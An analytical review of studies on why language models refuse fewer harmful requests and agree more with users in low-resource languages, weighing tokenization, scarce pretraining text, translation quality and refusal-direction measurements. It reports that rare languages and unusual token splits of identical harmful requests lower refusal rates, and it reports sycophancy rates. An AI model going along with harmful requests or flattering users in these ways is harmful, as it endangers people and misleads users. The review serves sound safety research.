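The claim of "causal evidence" is based on Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. Both have tokenizers that handle Indian scripts efficiently, and both were about as sycophantic in low-resource languages, most of them Indian, as in high-resource ones. In the zero-shot languages, sycophancy rose sharply. The researchers conclude that safety depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. But the paper notes that both models' developers also used more training data in their target languages.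 More text, more safety examples or a better tokenizer could each have produced the result. Comparing Sarvam-M's answers in Bengali and Assamese would be more informative, because the two languages share a script but not a resource tier.

The measure of fertility, tokens per word, is also biased towards the tokenizer explanation. The researchers treated anything between two spaces as a word, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages, don't put spaces between words. Whole phrases were therefore counted as single words, which inflates fertility in these languages. Some of the correlation between fertility and sycophancy may come from this difference in spacing.

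The number of tokens also affects the outcome. The researchers compared the two prepared answers by their average log-probability per token, which is closer to zero for more probable text. Suppose the agreeing answer has a total log-probability of −40, and the refusal has −36 over 15 tokens, an average of −2.4. If the tokenizer splits the agreeing answer into 16 tokens, it averages −2.5 and the refusal scores higher. If the tokenizer splits the same answer into 20 tokens, it averages −2.0 and the model counts as sycophantic. Doubling the token count of both answers would not change which one scores higher, so the distortion arises only when the tokenizer splits one answer more finely than the other. The study could have checked for this by comparing the token counts of the two answers in each language.

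A model that understood nothing would choose each answer about half the time. Mistral's sycophancy rate rose from 28.0% in high-resource languages to 57.2% in zero-shot ones, which looks more like a shift towards guessing than a stronger tendency to please the user. Guessing can't explain the rates above 70% that the paper reports for dangerous topics in some zero-shot languages. But a model with a poor grasp of Khmer might choose the agreeing answer simply because it repeats more of the user's words.

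The researchers found it alarming that the gap was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. For Mistral, the rise from high-resource to zero-shot languages was 28.8 points on dangerous topics and 29.0 on neutral ones. Poor comprehension or a flaw in the scoring would also produce equal gaps. A specific shortage of safety examples should produce a larger gap on tax evasion than on diets, so this result counts somewhat against that explanation.

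Finally, the translation system varied with the resource tier. One program handled nine high-resource languages, and another handled 13 lower-resource ones. Two fluent speakers of each language checked all the translations, so gross errors are unlikely, but any difference in style between the programs would look like an effect of resources.

### Empires and tokenizers

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, studied a much longer causal chain. Imperial intervention reduced the number of people who used a writing system, fewer users produced less web text, and less text led to tokenizers that split the script into more pieces. The outcome was tokens per written character in 45 scripts. Limbu, from the eastern Himalaya, needed 31.7 times as many as English.

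Fukui describes the results as consistent with "full mediation", meaning that empires affect tokenizers only through population and text. He bases this on a remaining direct effect of −0.22 that was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.39), but a sample of 45 can easily miss an effect. The indirect effect, the product of the chain's three steps, was (−0.68) × 1.08 × (−0.40) = 0.29. The direct estimate is three-quarters as large and has the opposite sign. If both were accurate, they would nearly cancel, leaving a total effect of about 0.07.

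Researchers often conclude that a gap has been explained because it is not statistically significant after an adjustment. Poelman and colleagues describe an example in Arnett and Bergen's study of agglutinative and fusional languages. When Arnett and Bergen used models whose training data was adjusted for byte premiums, the p-value of the gap between the two language groups rose to 0.077, and they concluded that the adjustment had explained the gap. But a gap with a p-value of 0.077 may well still exist. To support a claim of full mediation, a study would need to show that the whole confidence interval for the direct effect lies close to zero.

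The indirect effect is also uncertain. One method gives an interval from 0.006 to 0.756, and a more conservative one gives −0.044 to 0.667, which includes zero. Removing a single script, Coptic, lowers the estimate from 0.29 to 0.20, and removing Grantha raises it to 0.47. A confounder linked to both empire and token counts by a risk ratio of 1.61 could explain away the estimate. A ratio of 1.02, which almost any confounder would reach, would be enough to bring the lower end of the first interval to zero. Fukui reports all this and calls the evidence suggestive.

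Some of the support for the chain is weaker than it looks. On a fit index where values near 1 are good, the model scored 0.40 with 38 scripts and 1.01 with 45. Fukui attributes the earlier poor fit to the small sample, but if seven more scripts can change the fit this much, adding others could change it again. Good fit also can't establish the direction of the arrows, since a simple chain fits equally well with every arrow reversed. Another argument for the chain is that adding web text to speaker population raises R-squared from 0.43 to 0.79. This shows that web text helps to predict token counts, but neither regression includes a measure of empire.

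The hardest problem is the choice of scripts. The database covers 300 writing systems, but only 45 had enough suitable text for the analysis. Scripts whose users suffered most are likely to be missing, and those that remain despite heavy intervention may have had unusual advantages, such as a religious community that kept copying its texts. Fukui plausibly argues that the true disparity in token counts must be larger than the measured one, but the estimated effect of empire could be biased in either direction. Multilingual safety tests select languages similarly, because they can include a language only if a person or program can translate the requests into it.

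## Is too little pretraining text the cause?

According to the scarcity hypothesis, a model behaves less safely in Yoruba than in English because its pretraining data contained too little Yoruba for it to learn the language well, which limits what it can learn from later training. If this is right, more pretraining text in a language should make the model safer in it, while safety training alone should achieve little. The model should also often fail to recognise harmful requests in the language.

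If too little pretraining text is the cause, safety should also roughly follow the amount of text in each language, and it often does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three open models 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. But it complied more often in Japanese (25.0%) than in Thai (10.0%) or Arabic (6.1%), although the web has much more Japanese text than Thai or Arabic. Scarcity might explain the Yoruba result, but the higher rate in Japanese must have another cause.

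### Safety training that helped some languages more than others

The main evidence that safety training alone can't close the gap comes from an experiment on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) started from the version without safety training. They took HH-RLHF, a collection of English conversations in which people had picked the better of two answers, and machine-translated it into nine other languages. Five of the ten languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

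They trained one copy of the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it further with a reward model to get a second version. For comparison, they tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own safety-trained model. The translation program put the answers to harmful requests back into English, and GPT-4 sorted them into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers. The "harmful rate" in the table is the harmful share of all answers except the irrelevant ones.

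| Model | Harmful rate: high-resource | Harmful rate: low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages but by only 10 in the low-resource ones. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language helped neither group. The safety data were balanced across languages, so Shen and colleagues ruled out bias in them and suggested that the problem stemmed from scarce pretraining text.

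The timing of the gap doesn't support this inference. Before safety training, the model rarely refused anything in any language, so refusal rates hardly differed between languages. Anything that made safety training less effective in Igbo than in French would produce a gap at the same point, whether the problem was in the pretraining text, the tokenizer or the safety examples.

The harmful rate also hides most of what happened. Multiplying it by the share of relevant answers gives a rough breakdown of all the responses, in percent:

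| Model | Harmful: high / low | Refused: high / low | Irrelevant: high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no safety training | 26 / 20 | 7 / 5 | 67 / 75 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22 / 20 | 16 / 8 | 62 / 72 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 22 / 18 | 11 / 5 | 66 / 76 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 32 / 21 | 58 / 16 | 9 / 63 |

As a share of all requests, harmful answers were never more common in the low-resource languages. Refusals were much rarer there, and irrelevant answers were more common. Llama 2 Chat gave irrelevant answers to 63% of requests in low-resource languages, which suggests that it often didn't understand them or couldn't write a sensible reply. This is the study's best evidence that scarcity is a cause, but Meta never disclosed which languages its safety data covered, so fine-tuning mostly in English could also have contributed.

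Translation is a strong rival explanation. The same program translated the training examples, the test requests and the answers. If it was worse at Igbo than at French, the model learned from worse examples in Igbo, even though both languages had the same number. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation added noise, and they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

The quality of translated safety data differs between languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, describes one dataset whose Hausa translations fell below the quality threshold its makers had set, while Swahili translations from the same process passed comfortably. The Llama 2 experiment used a different dataset, but Hausa was one of its five low-resource languages. Poor machine translation may result from scarce text, but a developer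 could fix it by paying translators, without adding any pretraining data.

A weak reward model explains less, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't use one and also worked only half as well in the low-resource languages. The reward model could still account for the poor results of the second version, since in those languages it chose between good and bad answers no better than chance.

### Later safety training worked better

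Two newer experiments count against the prediction that safety training achieves little without more pretraining text. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports on small models fine-tuned with African-language safety data. Before the fine-tuning, many of the models' safe responses were safe only because the answers were too poor to help the user. Afterwards, the models more often refused properly or redirected the user. Llama 2 had made very little progress of this kind in low-resource languages.

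How well safety training carries over between languages depends on the model. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), researchers trained two models on safety data from high-resource languages alone. In one multilingual test, Gemma-2-9B then gave harmful answers to 1.16% of the requests and Qwen3-8B to 5.88%. Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.39% in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. The researchers found that adding data from the other languages made the transfer more stable.

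These results are compatible with the older ones. A model may need some minimum knowledge of a language before safety training works in it. Newer models generally train on far more text than Llama 2 did, so many languages may have crossed that minimum since 2023. Scarcity would then still matter for languages below the minimum, perhaps including Kamba, but would no longer explain gaps in Swahili. Better translations could equally well explain the improvement, because these experiments changed the models and the safety data at the same time.

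### Does more text help?

The direct test is to add text and see whether the gap shrinks. Shen and colleagues tried this by giving the same supervised fine-tuning to Llama 2 and to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages and 55.0% in high-resource languages, compared with 70.6% and 57.4% for Llama 2. The gap was therefore 13.2 points for both models. Shen and colleagues present ALMA's lower rate in low-resource languages as evidence that more text helps, but its rate was also 2.4 points lower in high-resource languages.

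This was a weak test of the hypothesis, so the failure to narrow the gap is little evidence against it. The low-resource text that Shen and colleagues mention comes from Flores-200, which has only a few thousand sentences per language, a tiny amount compared with a pretraining corpus.

Continued pretraining gave another model, AfriqueQwen-8B, much more text in African languages, but it had no safety training. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined it in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. The model answered some harmful requests even in English. In Twi, a language of Ghana, it often copied the request or invented Bible verses. More text doesn't create refusals by itself, though it may make later safety training more effective.

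Experiments on capability give stronger evidence about the effect of the amount of pretraining text, but they also show how easily researchers can mismeasure that amount. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) examined why models predict agglutinative languages such as Turkish less well than fusional ones such as English. The difference remained across 1,989 small single-language models trained on matched numbers of tokens, so scarcity seemed not to be the reason.

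However, languages with a high byte premium need more bytes for the same content, so equal numbers of tokens or bytes don't guarantee equal content. Arnett and Bergen therefore used the Goldfish models, whose developers had scaled each language's text by its byte premium. The agglutinative languages still had a higher average perplexity (143.6 against 132.6), a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Arnett and Bergen concluded that differences in performance come from differences in the amount of data, and that neither type of language is inherently harder to learn.

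This conclusion is too strong, because a difference of 11 points remained. The published test result is also inconsistent, because a t-statistic of 1.18 with this many languages gives a p-value of about 0.24, not the reported 0.077. The two analyses used different sets of models and different statistical tests, so the scaling of the text wasn't the only thing that changed.

More importantly, the experiment did not measure safety. A model could predict Turkish perfectly and still answer every harmful request in it. But the experiment does show how comparisons at equal gigabytes can mislead. A researcher who trained on the same number of bytes of Burmese and English and found a safety gap couldn't rule out scarcity as the cause, because the Burmese text would hold far less content.

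### Reading the cause from a learning curve

Testing a model at one level of text can't separate scarcity from other causes, but testing it at several levels can. A learning curve plots a model's error rate against the amount of training data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used such curves to find out when more data would make a classifier fairer. They divided its error for each group into three parts:

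- Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the available information.
- Bias is the error that a typical trained model adds because its design can't capture the real pattern.
- Variance is the error that comes from the luck of a limited training sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

With N, B and V for the three parts, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is the size of:

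(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)

If most of the gap is variance, the developer should collect more examples from the group with more errors. If most of it is bias, a more flexible model would help. If it is noise, the developer needs new information about each case, because more examples of the same kind won't close the gap. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, the only other way to equalise their errors is to add bias or variance, which usually means making the classifier worse for one group.

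They tested the method on census data from 32,561 people, training a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed high earners more often among women than among men. This gap fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, and they estimated that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The classifier also wrongly labelled men as high earners more often than women. They estimated that 8 points of this second gap would remain, about the same as the gap with the full data set. More data would therefore reduce the first gap but not the second.

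A gap remained among managers and executives, where the classifier missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. "Manager" may be too vague a category to predict women's pay well. If so, the remedy would be to record more detailed job titles.

The same method could test scarcity in language models. Chen and colleagues assume that the error rate eventually follows a curve of this form:

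error = floor + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the amount of data, while a and b set the height and steepness of the curve. The floor is the error that no amount of data removes, so it contains the noise and the bias. Suppose harmful compliance in two languages follows these invented formulas, with n in gigabytes of text after adjusting for byte premiums:

English: 2 + 40/√n

Language B: 12 + 40/√n

A model pretrained on 400 gigabytes of English text and 4 gigabytes of text in language B complies with 4% of harmful requests in English and 32% in B, a gap of 28 points. Increasing the B text to 400 gigabytes would lower the compliance rate in B to 14%, leaving a gap of 10 points. Scarce text therefore accounts for 18 of the 28 points. The other 10 must have another cause, perhaps the tokenizer, the safety examples or mistranslated test requests.

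A developer would need more than the 32% figure to learn this. Otherwise identical models trained on 1, 4 and 16 gigabytes of B would have harmful compliance rates of 52%, 32% and 22%. Each fourfold increase in text lowers the rate by half as much as the one before (20 points, then 10), so the rate approaches a floor of 12%.

Real curves would be noisier. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate because the shrinking part dominates at realistic sample sizes. The extra data must also resemble the data the model already has, so scripture can't be used to enlarge a corpus of conversations. A model's refusals also might not improve smoothly. If safety training works only above some minimum knowledge of a language, the curve could stay flat and then drop suddenly. Comparing Llama 2 with ALMA gives only two points on such a curve, too few to fit it.

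### Do models recognise harm in low-resource languages?

Researchers test whether a model recognises harm by examining its activations, the thousands of numbers that represent a request at each layer. They average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference gives a direction, and a request's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. Weakening the direction makes the model refuse less and strengthening it makes the model refuse more, which shows that the direction affects the model's behaviour.

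Wang and colleagues found that these directions were roughly parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless requests often lay too close together outside English. They blamed weak refusals on this poor separation, which the scarcity hypothesis would predict.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tested this explanation in June 2026 with three open models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The researchers calculated a direction from the high-resource languages alone, then used it to score requests in the other languages.

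They summarised the results with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Most languages scored above 0.85, including some in which the models rarely refused. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored lower than those in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the level at which a model refuses. Strengthening the signal restored many of the refusals.

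The separation also held for requests that native speakers had written or edited. In five varieties of Indonesian and related languages, Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.0% of harmful requests, Gemma-2-9B 14.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 16.2%. Classifiers applied to the models' activations, given one harmful and one harmless example in the language, reached a balanced accuracy of 89% for Qwen, 90% for Gemma and 71% for Llama, where 50% is chance. The activations of Qwen and Gemma, at least, contained far more information about harm than their refusal rates reflected.

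"Recognition" may be too strong a word for this. The harmful requests came from collections of requests for help with crimes and abuse, and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions. A model that had learned only the Khmer words for a few weapons and drugs could therefore separate many of them without understanding what the user wanted. Matched pairs of requests, in which a single word decides whether the request is harmful, would be a harder test.

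The models may have understood very little. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, their accuracy ranged from 23.0% to 34.5%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The answer format could explain part of this low accuracy. But the result fits an intermediate version of the scarcity hypothesis, in which a model was trained on enough text in a language to detect a dangerous topic but not enough to handle the request properly.

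The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests on average in the low-resource languages, but this doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers took it as a sign that the models still answered harmless requests, but a model that produces nonsense would also have a low refusal rate. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a request that was harmful.

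### Why other studies find almost no signal

Oppong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three open models of similar size. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then wrote a second version of each to suit the local culture. In 11 of the 12 model-language pairs, the harmful requests retained less than 10% of the English refusal signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, which retained about 27%. Results were similar for the literal and local versions, so cultural references don't explain the weak signal.

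*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, with English and Yoruba for comparison. The silhouette score measures the separation between harmful and harmless requests, and is near 1 when they form two tight clusters and near 0 when the clusters overlap.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation |
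|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The languages with the weakest separation have the most failures, as the recognition explanation predicts. But five languages in one model are weak evidence, and the first column includes irrelevant answers as well as harmful ones.

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

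| Study | What it compares | Result outside high-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* | How often a harmful request outscores a harmless one in the same language | Mostly above 0.85 |
| Oppong and colleagues | The average distance between harmful and harmless requests along the English direction, as a share of the English distance | Below 10%, with one exception |
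| Ivanova | How tightly each kind of request clusters | 0.05 to 0.17 |

Suppose that in English the average harmfulness score is 0 for harmless requests and 10 for harmful ones, and the model refuses anything above 5. In language B, the averages are 0 and 1, and scores typically vary by 0.5 around them. The gap between the averages is only 10% of the gap in English, and no harmful request comes near the threshold, so the model refuses nothing. Yet a harmful request in B outscores a harmless one about 92% of the time, so the score still separates the two kinds of request well within that language.

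The silhouette score can also be low because requests differ in topic, length and wording, which spreads their activations apart. The score uses the whole distance between points, so it can be low even when a single direction separates harmful from harmless requests well. Even the English score was only 0.356, although the model refused 95% of harmful requests in English.

The choice of layer also matters. In Bashkir, the internal pattern that most resembled the English refusal direction appeared in later layers than in English, and in Tajik it appeared in earlier ones. Measuring only the layer that works best for English could therefore miss a signal in another layer. Oppong and colleagues took their main measurements at a single layer.

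The two studies still conflict on Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B. Oppong and colleagues found a slightly negative retained signal in the literal translations, meaning that harmful requests scored a little lower on average than harmless ones. The June study found clear separation. The choice of harmless examples may explain the difference. The June study used translations of the same harmless requests in every language, whereas Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a different collection for English than for the African languages. Their measure therefore mixes the effect of harm with differences between the collections. Some of their "harmful" questions are also mild, such as a request for an antidepressant prescription, and may produce a weaker signal in any language.

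For Swahili and Amharic, the evidence favours the explanation that a harm signal exists but is too weak to trigger refusals. Twi, which the June study didn't cover, may be different. When Oppong and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B a question in Twi, it replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof, a language of Senegal. A model that misidentifies Twi has probably been trained on too little Twi text to recognise harm in it.

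### Where a failure sits and where it came from

A measurement inside a finished model shows where the refusal process breaks down, but not which stage of training caused it to break down.

In the example where harmful requests in language B score 1 and the model refuses only above 5, scarce text could have caused the low scores by leaving the model with a poor representation of what the words mean. So could a tokenizer that splits the words into meaningless pieces, or a translator who made a blunt request confusing. Alternatively, the scores might be normal for a less familiar language, and the threshold might be too high. If all the safety examples were in English, nothing in training would have linked a score of 1 to refusal. Examples in language B might have taught the model to refuse at scores as low as 0.5.

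The June study's experiments don't show that safety training is at fault and pretraining is not, although the contrast in its title between "action failures" and "representation failures" might suggest this. A weak representation can cause a failure to act, and safety training also changes representations, because both stages adjust the same parameters. Strengthening the signal restores refusals, but this would work whatever had weakened it, so the result doesn't identify the cause.

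Measuring the same model before and after safety training would narrow the possible causes. If harmful and harmless requests in language B were already close together before safety training, the safety examples couldn't have caused that closeness. But this comparison can't separate scarce text from a poor tokenizer, because developers choose both the pretraining text and the tokenizer before safety training begins.

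Tajik shows why data scarcity is hard to separate from other causes. It is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but is written in Cyrillic rather than Arabic script. In the June study, Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian. Ivanova found that the larger Qwen2.5-14B refused only 8% in Tajik. The two studies used different judges, and no native speaker checked the Tajik translations, but the difference is very large for two such similar languages. The pretraining data may have included too little Tajik in Cyrillic, or the tokenizer may split Tajik words into pieces that have nothing in common with those of the equivalent Persian words.

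## How much does tokenization contribute?

A tokenizer can put a language at a disadvantage even when plenty of text is available in that language. How it splits words affects how well a model learns to predict them and can also affect whether the model refuses a request. Researchers have shown both effects in controlled tests, but those tests don't measure how much of the safety gap between, say, Nepali and English comes from the tokenizer.

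### Building a vocabulary from frequent pairs

Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. This method counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (at first, single bytes) occurs in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. The developer sets the number of merges in advance, usually tens of thousands.

Suppose the sample contains the English words "the" 1,000 times and "then" 200 times, and the Scottish Gaelic word "thar" ("over") three times. The most frequent pair is "t" and "h", with 1,203 occurrences, so the first merge creates "th". The second merge joins "th" to "e", and the third joins "the" to "n". If the developers stop there, "then" is one token, while "thar", which is just as long, is three ("th", "a" and "r"). With enough Gaelic in the sample, "thar" would have become a single token. Fertility therefore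 partly reflects how much text in a language the tokenizer's developers used.

Regmi and colleagues ran the same passages, in English and in Nepali translation, through several released tokenizers. The last two columns give tokens per word.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | English | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 1.28 | 10.97 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 1.26 | 6.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 1.23 | 4.29 |
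| Llama-3 | 128,256 | 1.24 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 1.23 | 2.32 |

Fertility varies almost fivefold across tokenizers for Nepali but hardly at all for English. A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee lower fertility, since Qwen2.5 has a larger vocabulary than Llama-3 and still splits Nepali into more tokens.

### Effects in training and in use

A tokenizer determines which units a model learns about during training and how much content fits into the training budget. It also determines how each request is split up when someone uses the model.

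A language model normally uses the same tokenizer in training and in use, so comparing languages in a finished model can't separate the tokenizer's effects at each stage. Researchers can isolate the effect in use by splitting the same request into different tokens without changing the model. To include the effect in training, they have to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers.

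### Fertility and accuracy in 16 African languages

The correlational evidence comes mainly from *The Token Tax*, which ran 50 regressions of accuracy on fertility (tokens per word), using multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. All the slopes were negative, but only 24 were statistically significant, and only 12 after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. Fertility accounted for at most 52% of the variation in accuracy, and for less than 10% in 14 of the regressions.

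The fifty downward-sloping regression lines provide less evidence than their number suggests, because all the regressions use the same few languages, and scarce text could lower accuracy in the same languages each time. The researchers also warn that fertility partly reflects how much training data a language has.

The study includes two DeepSeek models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, that share a base model and a tokenizer. English led the African languages by 34.4 points in V3 but by only 22.9 in R1. Fertility can't explain that difference, but it may still have contributed to the gap in both models, since step-by-step reasoning could compensate for damage from the tokenizer.

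Comparisons within English are similarly confounded. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter records against 12 tokenizers. A tokenizer may give "Emily" a single token but split "Emilee" into two. Among the more common names, 47.2% of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. A difference remained after they adjusted for each name's frequency and length.

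Nayeem and Rafiei then matched 200 single-token names with 200 names split into several tokens on frequency, length and associated race and gender. The models' internal associations, such as how strongly they linked a name to competence in a hiring task, still differed systematically between the two sets. But voter records don't show how often a name appeared in a model's training text, and the researchers say their design doesn't isolate tokenization as a cause. The finding also matters for anyone who tests a model by swapping names in a request, because the swap may change how the tokenizer splits the text as well as the group the name suggests.

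### IndicSafe's test for unknown tokens

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri considered whether tokenization could explain the safety differences they found between 12 South Asian languages. They ran 5,000 of their requests through two tokenizers and found no "unknown" tokens, the placeholders that some tokenizers insert for text they can't represent. They concluded from this that gaps in script coverage did not cause the differences.

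This doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause more generally. The two tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, neither of which is among the ten models whose safety Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested. A tokenizer can also represent every character and still cut words into tiny pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer works on bytes, so it never needs an unknown token and would pass the same test, even though it uses about 11 tokens per Nepali word.

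The two chosen tokenizers are also unusually efficient, averaging 1.3 and 1.5 tokens per word across the 12 languages. Two of the tested models, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, use the Llama-3 tokenizer, which produces 3.76 tokens per word in Nepali, according to Regmi and colleagues. It would have been better to measure tokens per word with each model's own tokenizer, where the developer had released it, and compare the figure with that model's safety results.

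### Words on either side of a cutoff

Tokenizers give frequent words their own tokens, and a model would predict frequent words better anyway, so comparing words that have their own token with words that don't would be misleading. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using regression discontinuity, a method from economics.

Byte-pair encoding adds tokens one at a time, so the candidates are ranked, and the developer sets the cutoff by choosing a vocabulary size. With a cutoff of 32,000, the 31,999th candidate gets a token and the 32,001st stays in two pieces, although the two are almost equally frequent. If the model predicts the text of candidates just inside the cutoff much better than that of candidates just outside it, having a token is the likely reason.

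This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the cutoff is unrelated to how well the model would predict particular candidates, which is plausible because developers fix the vocabulary size beforehand. The second is that, if the tokenizer treated all candidates alike, the model's average performance would change smoothly with rank, including at the 32,000th place.

Too few candidates lie right at the cutoff for a precise estimate, so Lesci and colleagues fitted a line to 5,000 candidates around it and measured the jump at the cutoff. The estimate was unstable with windows of fewer than 500 candidates but settled with at least 1,000 on each side.

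In a model with 57 million parameters, text with its own token had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for text without one. This difference of 2.88 nats (natural-log units) means that having its own token made the text roughly 17 times as probable under the model. In models with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

Training did not seem to steadily reduce the effect of tokenization on the probability a model gives a word, although a model that had learned its language perfectly would give the word the same probability however the tokenizer split it. In the smallest model, the effect dropped sharply at first and then slowly grew. In the largest models, it did not seem to shrink over the course of training. The effect was about the same at 340 million parameters as at 850 million, but today's leading models are far larger, and the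 study doesn't show how big the effect is in them.

The experiment used only English, and its estimate of 1 nat applies to fairly rare pieces of text that are split into two tokens instead of being kept as one. Multiplying that estimate by the number of extra tokens in a Nepali word would therefore be a guess. The experiment also measured how well a model predicts words, not how often it refuses requests.

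### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

Training several models that are identical apart from the tokenizer is more expensive but gives a more direct answer. *TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 such models, with the same architecture, training data and starting parameters. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 123 models and 54 tokenizers. Its main comparison used the same text collection and number of training tokens for every model.

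The researchers measured bits per byte, the average amount of information a model needs to encode each byte of a text. Lower values are better, and unlike scores per token, they can be compared fairly between tokenizers. In every language, changing the tokenizer affected the result more than retraining with a different random seed did. The best tokenizer for one language was often not the best for another.

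Languages with the least training text were the most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. The effects of scarce text and of the tokenizer therefore depend on each other, and the share of the gap assigned to each depends on which one changes first, as with hours and hourly rates in the weekly pay example.

The researchers also tried the obvious remedy of giving low-resource languages a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer, but the models then predicted those languages less well. This may be because longer tokens occur less often, so each appears only a few times when there is little training text. Whatever the reason, the result is evidence against judging a tokenizer by fertility alone.

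### Reading a dialect letter by letter

Yang tested the effect of tokenization in practice on Standard and African American English. A tokenizer may keep "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three: "build", "in" and the apostrophe. Over whole texts, African American English needs only 0.07 more tokens per word on average.

Yang gave nine already trained models both dialect versions of a set of reasoning problems, split into single characters so that neither dialect benefited from multi-character tokens. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. It should have shrunk if the way the tokenizer splits the dialect at inference were the cause. In 93% of the paired texts, the models' predictions of what came next were still less certain for the African American English version.

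The result doesn't settle how much tokenization matters during training. All nine models had learned English from ordinary tokens, and retokenizing a request can't change what a model learned, or failed to learn, from the fragments of "buildin'". The two dialects also differ little in fertility (tokens per word), so the experiment had only a small difference to remove. It provides almost no evidence about languages that need three or five times as many tokens as English.

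Results for other dialects in the study are another reason not to equate more tokens with more difficulty. A program used fixed rules to rewrite the same passages in each dialect. The Indian and Singaporean English versions needed fewer tokens than standard English, but their perplexity per token was about 4.0 and 4.9 times as high. The African American English version needed more tokens, and its perplexity per token was 3.1 times as high. Some of this may be due to unnatural wording, since no speaker of these dialects wrote the texts.

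### Identical text, fewer refusals

The clearest evidence that tokenization affects safety behaviour comes from splitting the same request into tokens in different ways. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but the same characters could be split in a vast number of other ways, and models usually still understand the text when they are. However, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, report that some ways of splitting a harmful request make a model less likely to refuse it. Because the characters are identical, this effect comes from the segmentation itself rather than from a difference in wording or translation.

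Wolf and colleagues also examined the models' activations and found that the altered token splits weakened the refusal signal but made the request's topic no harder to detect than the same number of random splits did. When they added the refusal signal back, the models refused again. Similarly, in some low-resource languages, models detect harmful requests but often fail to refuse them, though the two failures may have different causes.

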